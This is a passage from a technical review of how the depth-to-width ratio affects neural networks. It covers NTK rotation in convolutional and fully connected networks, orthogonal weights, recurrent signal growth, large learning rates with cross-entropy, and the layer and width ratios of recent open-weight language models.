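|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.158 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.032 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.032 |

Adding blocks brings the network closer to its limit, even when there are as many blocks as neurons in the running signal. In a plain network, by contrast, adding layers at a fixed width increases the random variation. When M grows in proportion to n, the bound becomes 1/√L + 1/√n, so the limits commute during training too.

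The total number of parameters P is of order LMn. The bound is smallest when n grows like P^(1/3) and LM like P^(2/3), which gives an error of order P^(−1/6). Halving the error then takes 64 times as many parameters. In experiments with tanh networks after 15 steps, the hidden state's errors closely followed the predicted dependence on n and M. The output converged faster, and the authors conjecture that the middle term for the output is n/(LM), without the square root.

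The theorem requires smooth activations, clipped gradients and an M that grows at least as fast as n. Its constants grow faster than exponentially with the number of steps and training examples, so it gives no useful numerical guarantee for a long training run.

The paper also reports that the limit changes if n/(LM) stays positive. In common designs M is a few times n, so this ratio is of order 1/L and vanishes. But if M stayed fixed while L and n grew in proportion, n/(LM) would stay positive and L/n would matter again. A larger L/n would then make n/(LM) smaller and bring the network closer to the usual limit, which is the opposite of its effect in a plain network.

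### What this means for transformers

Transformers are residual networks, so the proportional limit of plain networks may not describe them. At the deeper language models' L/n of 0.215, a plain ReLU network would have a log-variance of about 1.1, which makes one standard deviation a factor of nearly 3. If a residual network multiplies its branches by 1/√L or 1/L, the corresponding random variation depends on width and vanishes as the model grows. Representation learning then comes from how the output and the learning rate are scaled.

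Many transformers have no branch multiplier and normalize the input of each block. For untrained one-layer linear blocks, a short calculation suggests that this also makes the ratio drop out of the limit. Each block adds about one unit to the average squared signal, so after l blocks the average is about l, and the next block changes the signal by a relative amount of about 1/√l. The random variations then add up to a relative variance of about 2/n, regardless of depth. This calculation does not cover training, where depth still matters, as the shift in the best learning rate under µP shows.

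Residual networks with constant multipliers and shaped transformers both keep the depth-to-width ratio in the limit, so skip connections alone do not remove it. Whether the theory of plain networks is relevant to a particular transformer therefore depends on how that transformer scales and normalizes its blocks.

The convergence theorems also leave out much of how people train transformers. Chaintron and colleagues extend their analysis to attention only formally, without a rigorous proof, and they keep the dimension of the query and key vectors bounded and omit normalization. The theorems assume that the number of training examples, P, and the number of steps stay fixed as the network grows, whereas language models usually train on more data as they get larger. In plain Bayesian networks, LP/n could matter even when L/n was negligible, and the theorems for residual networks do not rule out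 a similar effect when P grows with the network.

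## Kernel change measured in trained networks

The theory of plain networks at a fixed depth-to-width ratio covers initialization, the first gradient step and Bayesian posteriors, but not how much the NTK changes by the time gradient descent has fitted the training data. Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) measured this change for many combinations of depth and width in *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling*. The NTK generally changed more as the ratio rose, but the fully connected networks whose kernels changed most also made the worst predictions.

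### The experiment

A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image, using the same weights at every position. Each filter produces one *channel*, a map of its responses, and the number of channels C takes the place of the width. Matveev and colleagues varied the depth L from 2 to 32 convolutional layers and C from 16 to 256. Their networks used tanh activations and a linear output layer that took the average of each final channel as input.

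They compared these convolutional networks with fully connected tanh networks of width 9C. A convolutional neuron with a 3 × 3 filter also sums 9C inputs. The comparison uses L/C for both kinds of network, so a value of 1 corresponds to a true depth-to-width ratio of 1/9 in a fully connected network.

The networks learned to tell airplanes from frogs in CIFAR-10 images shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels, with 2,048 images for training and 2,000 for testing. Each network was trained by full-batch gradient descent on squared loss until the mean squared error fell to 0.1 or 100,000 steps had passed, with three runs per configuration. The biases had variance 1, and the weight variance times the number of inputs per neuron was 1 in the ordered phase, 3.44 at the critical point and 5 in the chaotic phase. In a tanh network, the distance between two similar inputs shrinks with depth in the ordered phase and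 grows in the chaotic phase.

The design excludes two other sources of kernel change. The experiments used a learning rate of 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the initial NTK, which is half the value at which the output starts to grow in the small model of Bahri and colleagues. They also subtracted each network's initial output, so the first error is the label with its sign reversed. By the sign-flip argument for the 2019 theorem on ReLU networks, the label-independent average change in the NTK is then zero at first order.

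Before training, they measured the excess dispersion, which is the dispersion of Θ(x, x) minus 1 and is therefore zero for a deterministic kernel. They estimated it from 1,000 random networks for each of 16 images. After training, they computed the NTK matrix for 256 training images and compared it with the initial one by its *rotation*,

R = 1 − ⟨Θ_T, Θ₀⟩ / (‖Θ_T‖ ‖Θ₀‖),

where ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖·‖ is the corresponding length. R is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two kernels. Doubling every entry leaves it at zero, so R ignores changes that only act like a different learning rate. For two inputs with diagonal entries of 1, raising the off-diagonal entry from 0.5 to 0.9 gives R = 0.04, and reversing its sign gives 0.4.

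### What the ratio predicts

Dispersion rose with L/C at the critical point and in the chaotic phase and stayed low in the ordered phase, as Seleznova and Kutyniok had found for fully connected ReLU networks. Rotation generally rose with L/C in all three phases. If the ratio alone controlled these quantities, the curves for different widths would coincide when plotted against it. They did so only in some cases:

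| | Dispersion, convolutional | Dispersion, fully connected | Rotation, convolutional | Rotation, fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Coincide for large L and C | Coincide | Separate | Roughly coincide |
| Chaotic | Separate | Coincide | Closer together | Roughly coincide |

In fully connected networks outside the ordered phase, the depth-to-width ratio is a fair guide to both how random the kernel is before training and how far training rotates it. In convolutional networks at the critical point, the ratio predicts only the randomness before training. Two such networks with the same L/C but different numbers of channels can start with equally variable kernels that training rotates by different amounts.

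Rotation and dispersion differ most clearly in the ordered phase. With 256 channels, rotation grew about tenfold with depth while dispersion hardly changed. The one-step theorem for ordered ReLU networks doesn't rule this out. Deep ordered networks are hard to train, and the deepest did not train at all. Matveev and colleagues suggest that the extra training steps deep ordered networks need may account for some of the rotation.

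Convolutional networks also moved further from the kernel regime at small ratios. Their kernels kept roughly the same direction, but the relative change ‖Θ_T − Θ₀‖/‖Θ₀‖ was of order one, so the kernels changed mainly in size. In fully connected networks at the critical point and in the chaotic phase, the relative change became small as the ratio fell, which the kernel regime requires.

These measurements cover much more of training than the theorems do, and they compare many widths and depths, which the earlier MNIST experiment of Seleznova and Kutyniok did not. But both measures concern the NTK, and neither shows whether the feature kernel changed or whether the representations of images in the same class became more alike. The measurements also cover only one task, and curves that coincide up to 256 channels do not prove that a limit exists.

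### More kernel change with worse predictions

At the critical point, the test accuracy of the fully connected networks fell as the ratio rose. In the chaotic phase it dropped to chance, although the networks had reached the same training error. Rotation increased over the same range of ratios. The convolutional networks stayed close to 90% accuracy in every phase, except at the largest ratios in the chaotic phase. At small ratios, their rotation was larger than that of the fully connected networks. Large rotation can therefore occur with both good and bad predictions.

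The experiment does not show that kernel movement caused the poor accuracy. A chaotic network maps similar images to very different outputs, so it can fit its training images without learning anything that carries over to new ones. To isolate the effect of the movement, one could fit the same data with each network's initial NTK held fixed and compare the accuracies.

The initial variance may also have contributed. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, calculated that for two nearby inputs in a critical tanh network, the logarithm of the squared distance drifts by a₁/n per layer. With a bias variance of 0.05, a₁ is −1.68, so after L layers the typical squared distance has changed by a factor of

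exp(−1.68 L/n).

The squared gradient follows the same law as it propagates backward. At a width of 64, the median squared gradient 96 layers below the output is 0.08 times its value at the output. The mean squared distance grows at the same time because a few networks have very large values, as in the log-normal law for ReLU networks.

The infinite-width critical variance is therefore slightly too small for a typical finite network, by about 8/n in this case. With the corrected variance, the median gradient in the example is 0.83 instead of 0.08. Caesar trained networks of width 64 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) with an initialization rule based on this correction. Shallow networks were slightly more accurate than with the standard rules at their usual settings, and deep networks were much more accurate. Matveev and colleagues used a variance of 3.44 at every width,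 so their deep, narrow networks may have been effectively ordered. Correcting the variance might recover some of the lost accuracy without changing the depth-to-width ratio.

### Orthogonal weights

Drawing the weights differently can remove much of the randomness without changing the network's shape. An *orthogonal* matrix rotates or reflects a vector but keeps its length. In a linear network with random orthogonal weights, the factor χ²ₙ/n in each layer becomes exactly 1, so the size of the signal no longer depends on depth.

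Day, Kahn and Roberts (2023), in *Feature Learning and Generalization in Deep Networks with Orthogonal Weights*, showed that, to leading order in 1/n, this also holds for tanh networks with weight variance 1/n and no biases. At this critical point the signal shrinks slowly with depth, so tanh acts more and more like a linear function. ReLU networks benefit less because each layer adds 5/n to the log-variance of the squared signal, and orthogonal weights remove only the 2/n that a linear network also has. The variance therefore still grows with L/n.

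Day and colleagues also measured the quantities that govern the NTK at leading order in 1/n, including those that determine how it changes during training. In tanh networks of width 20 with Gaussian weights, these quantities grew roughly exponentially once the depth passed the width, but with orthogonal weights they levelled off after about 20 layers. In *Criticality and Saturation in Orthogonal Neural Networks*, Guillen and Gerken (2026) later derived the layer-by-layer equations behind this levelling-off. For a single input, the solutions closely matched simulations of width-50 networks.

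Day and colleagues then trained networks of widths 30 and 100, with up to 50 hidden layers, on MNIST, and networks of width 30 on CIFAR-10. With Gaussian weights, deeper networks trained more slowly and ended with a higher test loss. With orthogonal weights, the MNIST loss hardly depended on depth beyond about 20 layers. Day and colleagues also tracked the NTK between a test image of the digit 6 and the training images of that digit in individual networks of width 30. With 30 hidden layers, this part of the NTK oscillated strongly in the Gaussian network and changed much less in the orthogonal one. Here too, the network whose kernel changed less learned faster and generalized better.

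The practical gain is small. With either kind of weights, the best networks of width 30 had three hidden layers on MNIST and four on CIFAR-10, and at such depths the two kinds performed almost equally well.

Day and colleagues conjecture that orthogonal weights reduce the noise and preserve feature learning. This is plausible at a given finite width, since the NTK still changed during training, but their measurements suggest that feature learning is lost in the proportional limit. If the quantities that drive the NTK are of order 1/n and stop growing with depth, the change in the NTK vanishes as the network grows, even at a fixed L/n, and the network returns to the kernel regime. For untrained networks, Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026) show in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* that orthogonal weights remove the leading fluctuations of order L/n, which extends the range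 of network shapes for which the theory that takes width to infinity first is accurate.

Orthogonal weights slow the accumulation at every critical point of a tanh network, but they stop it only in special cases. These points form a line, one for each bias variance, and away from the zero-bias end the activation stays nonlinear at every depth. At a bias variance of 0.05, Caesar's theory predicts a drift of −0.51/n per layer for orthogonal weights and −1.68/n for Gaussian ones, where n is the width. When depth equals width, the typical squared distance between nearby inputs then falls to 60% of its initial value with orthogonal weights and to 19% with Gaussian ones. The measured drift for orthogonal weights was 13 to 18% weaker than predicted, and Caesar has not found out why.

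### Recurrent networks and the square root of width

A recurrent network processes a sequence by applying the same weight matrix at every step, so the number of steps acts as its depth. Some recent models for long sequences use linear recurrences. At infinite width, the size of the signal behaves as if each step had its own matrix. Seleznova (2026) found in *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* that this infinite-width approximation fails at a much smaller depth than in a network with separate layers.

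For complex Gaussian weights of variance 1/n and an input of average size 1, the mean squared signal after k steps is exactly

Q = n/((k + 1)(k + 2)) · [Π(1 + j/n) − Π(1 − j/n)],

where both products run from j = 0 to k + 1. If k = c√n and n goes to infinity, this becomes

Q → (2/c²) sinh(c²/2) ≈ 1 + c⁴/24 for small c.

The correction is about k⁴/(24n²), so it becomes noticeable when k is comparable to √n. For a width of 10,000, where √n is 100, the exact formula gives:

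| Steps k | k/n | Mean squared signal, shared matrix | Mean squared signal, separate matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.04 | 1 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 1.82 | 1 |
| 300 | 0.03 | 9.9 | 1 |
| 400 | 0.04 | 177 | 1 |

A recurrent network stretches the signal along the same directions at every step, so the strongest directions come to dominate. In a plain network the directions change from layer to layer, and the mean stays at 1 while the spread grows. Gradients in the recurrent network grow by the same law as the signal. With real weights the growth is at least as fast, and in Seleznova's simulations ReLU recurrences exploded sooner than linear ones.

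These results describe only the start of training, and Seleznova leaves the effect on the NTK and on feature learning as an open problem. But they show that L/n is not a universal measure of how far a network is from its infinite-width limit. A ratio of 0.04 would look small enough in a plain network, but in a recurrence with k/n = 0.04 the signal has already exploded.

### Feature learning from large learning rates

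Wide networks in ordinary use also learn features, and one possible explanation is their depth relative to their width. Programmers usually use the standard parametrization, in which the weights have variance proportional to 1/n, and a single learning rate for all layers. In theory, training is then stable only if this rate shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, which leads to the kernel regime. In practice, the best rate often shrinks only like 1/√n, and the features still change during training.

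Haas, Bordt and colleagues, in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (NeurIPS 2025), tested whether finite-width effects that accumulate over many layers or many steps could explain the gap between theory and practice. They trained networks with only two layers of weights for a single pass through the data, so that neither kind of effect could accumulate much. The gap was larger than in deep networks. They also ruled out an explanation based on an early period of growing output, like that in the model of Bahri and colleagues, because a two-layer linear network with standard scaling still needs a learning rate of order 1/n.

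The explanation lies in the loss function. With a learning rate of n^(−α), the first step changes each output weight by about n^(−α), and the n changes add up to an output of order n^(1−α). The gradient for a hidden weight passes through an output weight of size 1/√n, so hidden activations change by order n^(1/2−α).

| Learning rate | Change in the output | Change in a hidden activation |
|---|---|---|
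| 1/n | order 1 | order 1/√n |
| 1/n^(3/4) | order n^(1/4) | order 1/n^(1/4) |
| 1/√n | order √n | order 1 |

With squared loss, an output of size √n produces an error of size √n, which makes the next step even larger. Classifiers and language models instead use *cross-entropy loss*, which first turns the outputs into probabilities. The error signal is the difference between a probability and 0 or 1, so it never exceeds 1, even when the outputs are very large. In what Haas and colleagues call *controlled divergence*, the outputs grow without bound as the network widens, but the activations and gradients stay finite. At a learning rate of order 1/√n, all weights between hidden layers keep producing order-one changes at infinite width and fixed depth.

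The theory also predicts the larger gap in two-layer networks. They have no weights between hidden layers to become unstable, so with cross-entropy, training stays stable at a learning rate that doesn't shrink with the width n. In experiments with plain gradient descent, the largest stable rate for deeper networks shrank roughly like 1/√n with cross-entropy and 1/n with squared loss. The cross-entropy result held for both image classifiers and small language models.

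This is strong evidence that wide networks do not need a sizeable L/n to learn features, but depth may still contribute to feature learning in narrow networks. In their abstract, Haas and colleagues conclude only that finite-width effects do not fully explain the discrepancy. Controlled divergence also cannot explain the rotation that Matveev and colleagues measured, because they used squared loss and a small learning rate.

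### The ratios of published language models

Developers of large open-weight models publish layer counts and widths, which give the depth-to-width ratio. The table uses DeepSeek-V3 from 2024 and two models from 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B. The last two columns give the standard deviation of the logarithm of the squared signal before training. The first of these, √(5L/n), is the value for a plain ReLU network of the same shape. The second, √(2/n), is a rough estimate for a residual network that normalizes each block's input.

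| | Layers L | Width n | L/n | Plain ReLU network | Residual estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61 | 7,168 | 0.009 | 0.21 | 0.017 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36 | 2,880 | 0.013 | 0.25 | 0.026 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 94 | 4,096 | 0.023 | 0.34 | 0.022 |

Even a plain network with one of these shapes would start with only moderate random variation, by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.4 in either direction. If the residual estimate is right, the real models vary by only 2 or 3%, and the model with the largest ratio is not the most variable.

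The depth-to-width ratio depends on how one counts depth and width. Each transformer layer contains two blocks, so counting blocks instead of layers doubles the ratio. Width can mean the width of the running signal or the number of hidden neurons in a feedforward network. Models such as DeepSeek-V3 send each token through a few of many small feedforward networks, called experts, and each expert in DeepSeek-V3 has only 2,048 hidden neurons.

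A small L/n is a poor predictor of how much such a model's representations change in training. In a residual network, the change depends on the branch multiplier, the output scaling and the learning rate, and may also depend on the amount of data. LP/n governs the Bayesian results for plain networks, and for these three shapes it reaches 1 with between 44 and 118 training examples. Nobody has shown that it plays a similar role in residual transformers.
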